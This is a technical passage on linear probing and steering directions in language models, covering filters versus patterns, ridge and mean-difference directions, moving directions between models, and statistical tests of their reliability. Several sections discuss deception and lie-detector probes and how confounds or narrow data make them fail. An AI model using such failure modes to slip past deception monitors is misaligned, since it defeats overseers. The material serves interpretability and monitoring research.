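A direction that detects a property well may have little effect on the output when added to a model's activations. A direction for detection should separate the classes widely relative to the noise along it, while a direction for steering should match how activations change when the property changes. Researchers who study brain signals call the first kind of vector a filter and the second a pattern.

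### Filters and patterns

Haufe and colleagues set out the distinction for brain imaging in 2014. A filter *w* combines many measurements *x* into one number, *wᵀx*, which estimates a hidden signal. A pattern *a* describes how the measurements change when the signal changes. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* calls the pattern a forward model and the filter a backward model, since the filter runs from the data to their source.

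Suppose a property s affects only the first of two coordinates, where it is mixed with a disturbance n, and the second coordinate contains the disturbance alone:

x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n.

The filter (1, −1) recovers s exactly, because x₁ − x₂ = s. The pattern is (1, 0), because an increase in s changes only x₁. The filter weights both coordinates equally in magnitude, although the second contains no information about the property by itself. *A toolbox for decoding BCI commands based on event-related potentials* likewise warns that an electrode with a large filter weight need not have a signal that resembles the signal of interest. For the same reason, *Envelope reconstruction of speech and music highlights stronger tracking of speech* converts its filters into patterns before interpreting them.

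Adding the filter (1, −1) to an activation raises s by 2 and lowers n by 1. If n represents formality, the steered text may become less formal. Whether the filter or the pattern steers the property better depends on what the later layers read, so the algebra alone cannot settle it. If they read only x₁, a push along the filter has 71% of the effect of an equally long push along the pattern. If they compute x₁ − x₂, which cancels n, the same push along the filter has 41% more effect than the one along the pattern.

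### From filter to pattern

To find the pattern that belongs to a filter, predict each coordinate from the filter's output ŝ = wᵀx. The best linear coefficient for coordinate j is the covariance of xⱼ and ŝ divided by the variance of ŝ. With T as the covariance of all the activations together, the covariances of all the coordinates with ŝ form the vector Tw, and the variance of ŝ is wᵀTw. The pattern is therefore

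a = Tw/(wᵀTw).

The denominator is a single number, so the pattern's direction is the covariance times the filter. With several filters, the outputs may be correlated, and the general formula in *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* multiplies by the inverse of the outputs' covariance instead of dividing by one number.

In the two-coordinate example, if s has variance 1 and n has variance 4, then T has the rows (5, 4) and (4, 4), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, 0), as expected.

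For LDA, w is Σ⁻¹δ. As shown earlier for unlabelled data, TΣ⁻¹δ is a multiple of δ, so the LDA filter's pattern is the mean difference, up to scale. In the earlier example with variances of 100 and 1, LDA's weights (0.1, 2) convert back to (10, 2), the difference between the class means.

Treating the mean difference as a filter and converting it to a pattern generally changes its direction. In that example, with balanced classes, the conversion gives (1,260, 54), which exaggerates the high-variance coordinate almost fivefold. It is therefore better to use the mean difference without converting it.

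The conversion also does not remove sampling noise. With more coordinates than examples and a ridge close to zero, all training examples from the same class have the same projection onto the LDA direction. Multiplying this direction by the sample's total covariance then gives exactly δ̂, the estimated mean difference, including its noise. In the running case, with 50 examples per class and centres 8 apart, the resulting pattern still has an alignment of only 0.53. It would also contain any confound in the class means, which Contrastive Covariance Steering tries to correct.

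### Mass-mean probing

Marks and Tegmark used the same distinction for truth directions in Llama 2. They considered a case in which truth and an unrelated feature have non-orthogonal directions. Logistic regression then tilts its direction away from truth to cancel the unrelated feature. Their alternative, mass-mean probing, takes the mean difference as the truth direction. To classify new data from the training distribution, it also multiplies this direction by Σ⁻¹, which gives the LDA filter.

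They then added the directions to activations at the end of false statements and subtracted them at the end of true ones. The statements were Spanish–English translations, and the directions came from other data. A score of 0 means that the model's judgement did not change, and 1 means that it judged false statements to be true as confidently as it normally does true ones, or the reverse.

| Direction, trained on city statements | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
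|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Mean difference | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |

The large advantage in the 13-billion-parameter model nearly disappears in the 70-billion one. Part of the advantage may come from the lengths of the vectors. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that, by the probe's own score, it moved the average false statement to the average true one. If φ is the angle between the probe's direction and the mean difference, this scaling makes the probe's vector cos φ times as long as the mean difference. If only the component along the mean difference affects the output, the probe's effect is cos²φ times that of the mean difference. A cosine of 0.4 would reduce the effect to 16%, close to the ratio of 0.13 to 0.77.

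Successful steering does not show what a direction represents, either. In the 13B model, a mean difference between likely and unlikely continuations of nonfactual text scored 0.70 and 0.54 for steering, although it was a poor classifier of truth overall. Among the translation statements, truth has a correlation of 0.95 with log probability, so steering towards likely text can look like steering towards truth.

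### Between LDA and the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole range of directions at equal side effects. They computed

w(λ) ∝ (S + λI)⁻¹δ̂

for 13 ridge constants λ from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, where τ is the average within-class variance per coordinate, and added the mean difference as the end point. A ridge of τ is equivalent to linear shrinkage with a weight of 0.5, and 100τ to a weight of 0.99. There were fewer examples than coordinates, so the smallest ridges do not give the true LDA direction.

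The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, all instruction-tuned, each at a layer a little under halfway through. For truthfulness, Sadeghi and Becker estimated directions from 2,944 answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. For sentiment, they used 1,000 Yelp reviews. They measured three things on other data:

- Detection is the AUROC of the projection onto the direction.
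- Steering is the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, it is the change in the log-odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones as the next word.
- The side effect is the average change in next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

They tried each direction at six strengths and interpolated to compare the directions at the same small side effect, so that a direction could not gain an advantage simply by disturbing the model more.

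Detection peaked at a ridge near τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 with the mean difference. Steering peaked at a ridge between 10τ and 316τ. The table gives the ridge values within one standard error of the best, and the steering effect at τ as a fraction of the mean difference's effect. The texts used to estimate the directions differed from the steering prompts in the main runs but matched them in a control, shown in the last column.

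| Concept | Model | Best ridge for detection | Best ridge for steering | Steering effect at τ | With matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | τ–3τ | 316τ | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | τ | 100τ–316τ | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.3τ–τ | 32τ | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | τ | 10τ–32τ | 1.00 | 0.54 |

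The best ridge for steering was larger than the best ridge for detection in all six cases, and this was also true with matched texts. In a sweep over ten layers per model, the best ridge for steering was again larger in 59 of 60 combinations, although the two ranges overlapped in four of them. It was also larger in the four cases where Sadeghi and Becker could make the comparison when steering by rotation instead of addition.

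It is less certain whether an intermediate direction steers better than the mean difference. For sentiment, the best intermediate direction had 27 to 56% more effect than the mean difference on data not used to choose it. With matched texts, this gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. For truthfulness, no direction clearly beat the mean difference at the main layer, but some did at other layers.

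A simple calculation explains much of the gap. It assumes that the output responds only to the part of the push along the mean difference, so the predicted effect is the direction's cosine with the mean difference times the relative strength of the push that the limit on side effects allows. At the detection end, the cosine is only 0.25 to 0.46, and the push can be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong. Across the 14 directions, the predicted effects correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 to 1.00. The predictions were too low for sentiment in Llama and Qwen and for both concepts in Gemma, so other components of the push must matter there too.

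In Gemma, the mean difference barely detects truthfulness (AUROC 0.60) but still steers the model. According to Sadeghi and Becker, much of the mean difference's length lies in directions that neither detect nor steer. Noise in high-variance coordinates would explain this. A moderate ridge suppresses that noise, which may be why intermediate directions sometimes steer better. A mean difference computed from 50 examples per class would contain far more of this noise than Sadeghi and Becker's did, so the best ridge for steering could be smaller than in their table.

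The truthfulness and sentiment tests measured probabilities under weak steering. In Llama, for example, steering with the mean difference multiplied the likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false one by about 1.4. A separate experiment examined generated answers to 4,000 factual questions. Its mean difference separated questions that the model never answered correctly in six attempts from the rest. The model had declined to answer most of the questions in the first group, so the direction largely represents abstention.

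Sadeghi and Becker studied wrong answers that the model rarely repeated when asked again. Adding the mean difference turned 44% of these into abstentions in Llama, 30% in Qwen and 18% in Gemma, after subtracting the rate without steering. The best detection direction gave 32%, 28% and 18%, so the mean difference had a clearly larger effect only in Llama. For detecting this concept, cross-validation chose ridges of 3τ to 32τ, which overlap with the best values for steering elsewhere.

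### Moving directions between models

Filters and patterns also need different rules when someone moves them from one model to another. Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear map from model A's activations to model B's on neutral text, h_B ≈ Mh_A + b, and a separate map back, h_A ≈ M′h_B + b′. A steering vector v is a displacement. The constant b cancels when two mapped activations are subtracted, so v becomes Mv. A detector is a rule for computing wᵀh_A. Substituting the map back gives

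wᵀh_A ≈ (M′ᵀw)ᵀh_B + constant,

so the detector becomes M′ᵀw.

Detectors and steering vectors worked much worse when moved between models by the wrong rule. Detectors moved into Gemma by the correct rule had 86 to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of Gemma's own detector, compared with −10 to 17% by the rule for steering vectors. Gemma's mean difference, moved into the other models by the correct rule, had 62 to 81% of the steering effect of each model's own vector. It had almost no effect when moved by the rule for detectors.

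Across all 12 combinations of concept and ordered model pair, detectors kept 81 to 91% of their AUROC above chance, while mean differences kept 44 to 93% of their steering effect. Detectors kept a larger share in 11 of the 12. This comparison favours detectors, because AUROC changes little near its maximum. When detection was measured by the separation between classes in standard deviations, detectors kept 65 to 79% of it, a larger share than steering in nine combinations. The maps fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text, which may account for some of the lost steering effect. Nine of the 12 combinations were inconclusive by the thresholds that Sadeghi and Becker set in advance.

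### When success means a high probe score

A probe's own score is poor evidence that steering works. In *RAPTOR*, Gao and colleagues used tuned ridge probes to steer towards or away from four concepts and reported a 100% success rate in all eight settings. They counted steering as successful when the probe's own probability reached 0.9999 or fell to 0.0001.

The method guarantees this result. If an activation has score g = wᵀh + b, adding αw/‖w‖ changes the score to g + α‖w‖. A probability of 0.9999 requires a score of 9.21, so Gao and colleagues set

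α = (9.21 − g)/‖w‖

whenever the score is too low. A probe trained on random labels would also succeed every time. Pushing along w is the shortest way to raise the probe's score, whatever it does to the text.

The difference shows in one of their sample outputs, where steering towards hate speech replaced a sentence about social media with one praising diverse perspectives and an inclusive society. The steering strengths also varied widely, with medians between 3.6 and 12.4 but a maximum of 249.

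Gao and colleagues ran a separate test on generated text, using 100 neutral prompts about films with three random seeds each. A judge model rated each text from 1 to 10 without being told which method had produced it. Only 160 of the 300 cases had valid outputs from every method. In these, the average strength of the target sentiment was 1.74 without steering, 2.14 with GCS and 2.88 with the ridge probe. The two steering methods received almost the same ratings for quality and naturalness.

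This is evidence that a probe's direction can influence text, but the effect is small on a ten-point scale, and excluding almost half the cases could have biased it. The probe classified more accurately than the mean difference in the main benchmark, but this does not show that it steers better, because the steering test did not include the mean difference.

### Why a steering vector fails

Even when steering works on average, it can have no effect or the opposite effect on individual prompts. Braun looked for measurements on the training activations that predict which behaviours a mean difference can steer reliably. Across 36 data sets, steering was more reliable where either directional agreement or separability was high. Directional agreement is the cosine between the individual pair differences and the steering vector. Separability is how well positive and negative activations separate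 along that vector.

Small samples can inflate both the separability of the two classes and the average cosine between the pair differences and their mean. Each difference contributes to the mean it is compared with, so even differences that are pure noise have an average cosine of about 1/√n with the mean of n pairs, or 0.14 for 50 pairs. Leaving each pair out of the mean before comparing it removes this bias. Measuring separability on held-out examples avoids the other.

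Low directional agreement can also have two causes. Suppose the average cosine is 0.2. In one case, every pair difference contains the same shift plus a large amount of independent noise, so each cosine is close to 0.2. The mean of 50 pairs has an alignment of 0.82 with the shared shift, and the mean of 500 has 0.98. A poor vector in this case results from estimation error, and more data will improve it.

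In the other case, the differences all lie along one line, but 60% point one way and 40% the other. Each cosine is 1 or −1, and the average is again 0.2. If the behaviour follows these differences, the vector pushes 40% of prompts the wrong way, however many pairs were used to compute it. No single vector can fix this, because the direction of the required push depends on the context. Telling the two cases apart requires looking at the individual cosines.

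Braun attributes unreliable steering mainly to behaviours that a single direction approximates badly. Two results support this. First, most of the vectors in the main experiments had already converged. Second, when Braun built vectors for each behaviour from seven types of prompt, they pointed in distinct directions but performed similarly overall, and their success was correlated across the data sets. Sampling noise in individual vectors would not explain why they all tended to do poorly on the same behaviours. The evidence is indirect, since it comes from correlations in a single model, Llama 2-7B-Chat.

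Another possible cause is steering at a layer where the property is still readable but no longer affects the output much. In Sadeghi and Becker's sweep of Llama, the AUROC for truthfulness fell only from 0.946 at layer 10 to 0.937 at layer 28, but the steering effect of the mean difference fell from 0.455 to 0.011, even though the permitted side effect was larger at the later layers. More labelled examples from layer 28 would make the detector more precise but probably do little to improve steering.

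## Testing whether a direction is reliable

When coordinates outnumber examples, even a perfect fit to the training data is weak evidence that a direction is reliable. Tests for sampling noise come first because they reuse the same activations, while tests for confounding usually need new examples.

### Disjoint halves

Split the examples into two halves with nothing in common and estimate a direction from each. Write the two estimates as δ + e₁ and δ + e₂. The errors are independent, so they are almost at right angles to each other as well as to δ. The dot product of the estimates is therefore about ‖δ‖². If E is the expected squared error of each half's estimate, the cosine between them is

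r ≈ ‖δ‖²/(‖δ‖² + E) = c²,

where c is the alignment of each estimate.

In the running case, with 50 examples per class and class centres 8 apart, each half has 25 examples per class. Its alignment is 0.40, so the two halves have a cosine of about 0.16. All the examples together have half the squared error of one half, which gives the full-sample direction an alignment of

√(2r/(1 + r)),

or 0.53. The expression under the root is the Spearman–Brown correction, which dates from 1910.

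A cosine of 0.16 can be far above chance or no better than chance, depending on how variance is spread across the coordinates. If all 4,096 coordinates have equal variance, two directions made of pure noise typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero. If the variances are unequal, the typical size is roughly one over the square root of the participation ratio. The power-law spectrum described earlier has a participation ratio of 16, so pure noise could easily give a cosine of 0.25. Random directions that ignore the covariance are therefore too easy a baseline to beat, and directions computed from permuted labels are a better one.

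*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (Said, Oguntade and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to mean differences for sentiment, with about 30 pairs in each half. Across four models, the cosine between the two halves' mean differences at the last token was 0.74 to 0.87 in English but only 0.10 to 0.40 in Yoruba. In the model with the lowest Yoruba cosine, a logistic probe on the same layer still classified 62.5% of new Yoruba messages correctly. Probe weights were less reproducible than mean differences in all 23 comparisons, but the layers had been chosen to make the mean differences stable.

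Agreement between directions built from separate halves of the data also gives a baseline for judging how similar the directions for two concepts are. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) built emotion directions in a speech model from separate groups of speakers. The two directions for anger had a cosine of 0.65, but the directions for anger and surprise had a cosine of 0.60, so the data barely distinguished the two emotions. When the directions shared speakers, about a third of the apparent similarity between emotions came from the voices. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same baseline, with different patients in each half.

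### Why overlapping subsamples mislead

Another common test repeatedly drops some of the data and compares the resulting directions. Suppose each subsample keeps a fraction f of the n examples per class. Two random subsamples then share about f²n examples per class, which contribute the same errors to both estimates. The expected dot product of the two errors is

2 tr(Σ) × f²n/(fn)² = 2 tr(Σ)/n.

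This is the expected squared error of the full-sample estimate, now called E. The squared error of each subsample is E/f, so the cosine is about

r ≈ (‖δ‖² + E)/(‖δ‖² + E/f).

In the running case, ‖δ‖² is 64 and E is 164. Two random 80% subsamples give (64 + 164)/(64 + 205), or 0.85, although each direction has an alignment of only 0.49. With no signal at all, the cosine would still be f, or 0.80. Solving for the alignment of the full-sample direction gives

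√[(r − f)/(r(1 − f))].

Gao and colleagues measured stability by dropping 20% of the data in each of 20 runs. The median score, averaged over layers, was 0.90 for the tuned ridge probe and 0.81 for the fixed penalty. If probes behaved like mean differences, these scores would correspond roughly to alignments of about 0.75 and 0.25. A small gap between scores from overlapping subsamples can therefore reflect a large difference in alignment. Their theoretical formula for stability requires independent subsamples, so it does not apply to these scores.

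Braun's convergence study compared directions computed from subsets of pairs with a reference direction computed from 500 pairs that included those subsets. The cosine similarity between a subset's direction and the reference is approximately the subset direction's alignment with the true direction divided by the reference's. Because the two share pairs, their cosine similarity rises with subset size even if the data are pure noise. In that case it is √(m/500) for m pairs, which gives 0.17 at 15 pairs and 0.55 at 150.

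*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) reports several stability checks on one direction in the activations of a model that scores other models' responses. The direction has 4,096 coordinates and represents preferences shared by 941 people.

| What changed between fits | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Random starting point | 0.9999 |
| Train/test split, with overlapping data | 0.865 |
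| Half of the people, with none in common | 0.372 |

The first result shows only that the optimiser converged. The third, which compares directions fitted to two halves of the data, is the best guide to what new data would give, though each direction was fitted to fewer examples. Even so, the two directions gave scores with a correlation of 0.92 on held-out pairs, and their accuracies differed by only 0.002. This can happen when two vectors differ mainly in directions along which activations hardly vary. Agreement between scores may be enough for detection, but steering and removal use the vector itself.

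### Keeping related examples together

If the two halves of the data share templates, topics or authors, they also share errors, so the cosine between their directions overstates reliability. Suppose each class in the running case has ten templates with five examples each, and the template accounts for 20% of the variance. Random halves then give directions with a cosine of about 0.38, which implies an alignment of 0.74 for the full sample. Splitting the data so that the halves have no template in common lowers the cosine to 0.10, which implies the correct alignment of 0.42.

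Said and colleagues kept all the pairs on a topic in the same half and averaged over 100 random splits. Their results still depended on which topics they used for evaluation. In the smallest Gemma model, the Yoruba cosine ranged from −0.12 to 0.28 across 18 choices of topics.

### Permuted labels

A permutation test estimates what the procedure would produce if labels and activations were unrelated. With matched pairs, one randomly swaps the labels within each pair and repeats the analysis. After m permutations, b of which do at least as well as the real labels, the p-value is

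(b + 1)/(m + 1).

Adding one to both the numerator and the denominator counts the original labelling, so the p-value is never zero, as *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) explains. With 199 permutations, the smallest possible p-value is 1/200, or 0.005.

Each permutation has to repeat every step that used the labels, including the choice of layer and penalty. Shuffling only the test labels checks one fixed classifier. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) recommends retraining after each shuffle to test whether any classifier can be learned. In an experiment in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026), repeating the selection step raised the 95th percentile of the permuted scores from 0.676 to 0.715. A real score of 0.70 would therefore have been significant at the 5% level only if the selection step was not repeated.

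If pairs from one topic have related errors, their labels should be swapped together. With five topics, this allows only 32 patterns of swaps, and these give only 16 distinct results because reversing all the labels leaves accuracy and split-half cosine unchanged. The p-value therefore can't fall below 0.06, however many pairs each topic contains.

A small p-value only lets us reject the hypothesis that labels and activations are independent. A direction that tracks text length could pass the test as easily as one that tracks honesty.

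### Choosing a layer without inflating the score

Suppose the activations contain no information about the property, and someone tests a probe from each of 32 layers on 20 held-out examples. Each probe gets ten right on average, with a standard deviation of 2.2. If the probes' results are independent, the best probe gets 14.5 right on average, or 73%, and there is a 49% chance that at least one reaches 75%. With 200 held-out examples, the best probe would average about 57%.

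Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so choosing the best layer usually inflates its score less than it would if the errors were independent. Trying several penalties and token positions increases the inflation. The number of options alone isn't enough to calculate the right correction, because their results are related. Repeating the whole search on permuted labels accounts for this dependence.

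Nested cross-validation separates selection from evaluation. With 50 pairs from ten topics, it works as follows:

1. Set aside two topics, containing ten pairs, as an outer test set.
2. Divide the other eight topics into four inner folds. Fit every combination of layer and penalty on three folds, score it on the fourth, and rotate.
3. Choose the combination with the best average score and refit it on all eight topics.
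4. Score the two outer topics once.
5. Repeat until every topic has been in the outer test set, then combine the scores.

Scaling, covariance estimation and any dimensionality reduction should be done inside the cross-validation loop. The result estimates how well the whole procedure works with 40 training pairs. It does not measure the reliability of any one direction, because the selected layer may differ between outer folds.

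A direction may be unreliable if the selected layer varies widely with the choice of topics. In the smallest Gemma model, Said and colleagues' selection rule picked 12 different layers across 18 choices of Yoruba topics, compared with five across 20 choices of English topics.

### When the reproducible direction is a confound

Stability tests cannot detect a confound that is present in both halves of the data. In one Yoruba setting, Said and colleagues' rule would have chosen a layer with a split-half cosine of 0.943, but that layer's direction had an absolute cosine of 0.997 with a direction that separated long messages from short ones. They therefore excluded layers where this absolute cosine exceeded 0.15.

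Formatting differences can also produce high held-out accuracy. Eldagla and colleagues found that released code for an earlier method stored preferred responses as ordinary text and rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks. Held-out accuracy was about 0.98 with this error and 0.59 without it. Split-half and permutation tests would not have revealed the error, because the formatting difference was a strong, reproducible signal.

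A direction can depend on the source of the text used to find it. Eldagla and colleagues had two language models write contrasting examples of six concepts from identical prompts. Directions from separate halves of one model's text had cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.99. Directions from the two models' texts had an average cosine similarity of only 0.67, and for the concept of repetition it was −0.25.

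Several checks can expose such confounds:

- Compare the direction with ones for length, topic and format. This finds only the confounds that someone thought to measure.
- Add matched negatives, which share the suspected confound but lack the property. A deception detector could be tested on honest answers given under pressure, on mistakes and on fiction. High scores on these examples show what else it detects.
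- Make the groups equal in length or format and test again. *Rift* (2026) did this for length, and its deception scores still separated the classes perfectly.

Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, test whether a probe can succeed by recognising individual words or topics. The researcher assigns each word or topic an arbitrary label, uses that label for all its examples, and trains the same type of probe. If the probe also does well on new examples from the same topics, it can recognise topics without learning anything general. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the arbitrary ones. With 4,096 coordinates, a probe can memorise many arbitrary labels, so low selectivity is a reason to test on new topics, but it does not prove that the activations lack the property.

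### Held-out domains

A transfer test applies the fitted direction, without refitting, to examples from a different source. Directions often fail this test even when their held-out accuracy on the original source is excellent. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, every truth probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own domain, but one scored 0.28 on a different domain. *The Truth Was Never Gone* describes two probes that were both perfect on held-out examples of the kind used for training, but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same set of rival trials.

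A test on a new domain can rule out a suspected confound only if the domain differs from the training data in that respect. In *Rift*, a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the lies in all three subjects shared a template, and the probe may have learned to recognise it. The result is evidence that the probe works across subjects, but it doesn't test whether the probe works across formats. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* found that a truth probe trained on bare statements could perform poorly in chat settings, so it also tested a version adapted to them.

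A direction can fail to transfer because the training examples were too narrow to identify a general direction that does exist. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on more varied styles of text, and they reached an average AUROC of about 0.98 on styles not used in training. This suggests that the earlier failures in those models were caused by narrow data rather than by the probes being linear.

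A direction may also stop working because the model has changed. Leask and Al Moubayed found that simple transformations of the activation space partly explain why some probes fail after fine-tuning. A direction therefore needs retesting after each further round of training, and if it fails, the model may still represent the property.

### Baselines for steering

Steering needs its own test because a large enough push in any direction can change a model's output. The usual baseline is a random direction of the same length. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) also matches the size of the push at each position. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations within a plane, and rotating them within a plane defined by two random directions had little or no effect in five of six models.

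Outperforming a random direction shows that the choice of direction matters, but this test is easy to pass because activations vary little along most random directions, and changes along them may have little effect on later layers. Vectors estimated from permuted labels are a stricter baseline because they contain the same kind of sampling noise as the real vector. They should have the same length as the real vector, and the comparison should include side effects on unrelated text. If the suspected confound is formality, a formality vector is a useful third baseline.

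Measurements on activations cannot replace testing a direction by steering with it. Across 50 behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relation between steering success and the distance between the class means. Braun did find a relation between steering success and class separation, but measured separation relative to the spread within each class.

### A protocol for 50 pairs

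Suppose there are 50 matched pairs from ten topics, five per topic, and each activation has 4,096 coordinates.

1. Before looking at any results, choose four candidate layers, three penalties and one token position. List the likely confounds, and collect at least 20 matched negatives and a small labelled set from another source.
2. At one layer fixed in advance, split the topics into two groups of five and compute the cosine between the two mean differences. Average it over 100 random splits.
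3. Run nested cross-validation with five outer folds of two topics each. If examples within a topic are related, the accuracy is less certain than 100 independent examples would make it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with labels swapped by topic, 199 times. The cross-validation requires about 49,000 small fits, but the activations need computing only once.
5. Fit the final direction on all 50 pairs and test it on the matched negatives and the other source. If it flags none of 20 matched negatives, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 14%.
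6. For steering, compare the vector with random and permuted-label vectors on new prompts.

The split-half cosine r also gives an estimate of how many pairs are needed. To reach an alignment of A, the required number is about

50 × [(1 − r)/(2r)] × [A²/(1 − A²)].

| Split-half cosine | Estimated alignment with all 50 pairs | Pairs needed for an alignment of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.31 | 2,000 |
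| 0.16 | 0.53 | 560 |
| 0.49 | 0.81 | 110 |
| 0.68 | 0.90 | 50 |
| 0.85 | 0.96 | 19 |

The second row matches the running case with no correlation between partners, and the third matches it with a correlation of 0.8. The estimates assume that new pairs come from new topics in the same proportion, and they are very uncertain when r is close to zero.

Collecting more pairs of the same kind is worthwhile when the split-half cosine clearly exceeds the permuted values but the estimated alignment is too low for the intended use. A detector that already passes the tests in steps 3 and 5 may not need more pairs.

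If the cosine does not exceed the permuted values, the property may be absent at that layer or the sample may be too small. Doubling the number of topics can help distinguish these two explanations. In the running example, doubling would raise the cosine from 0.16 to 0.28, while chance cosines would stay about the same size.

If the direction is reproducible but fails on matched negatives or on data from another source, more pairs of the same kind will not help. The new examples have to separate the property from the confound, for instance by including both honest and deceptive answers in every format.
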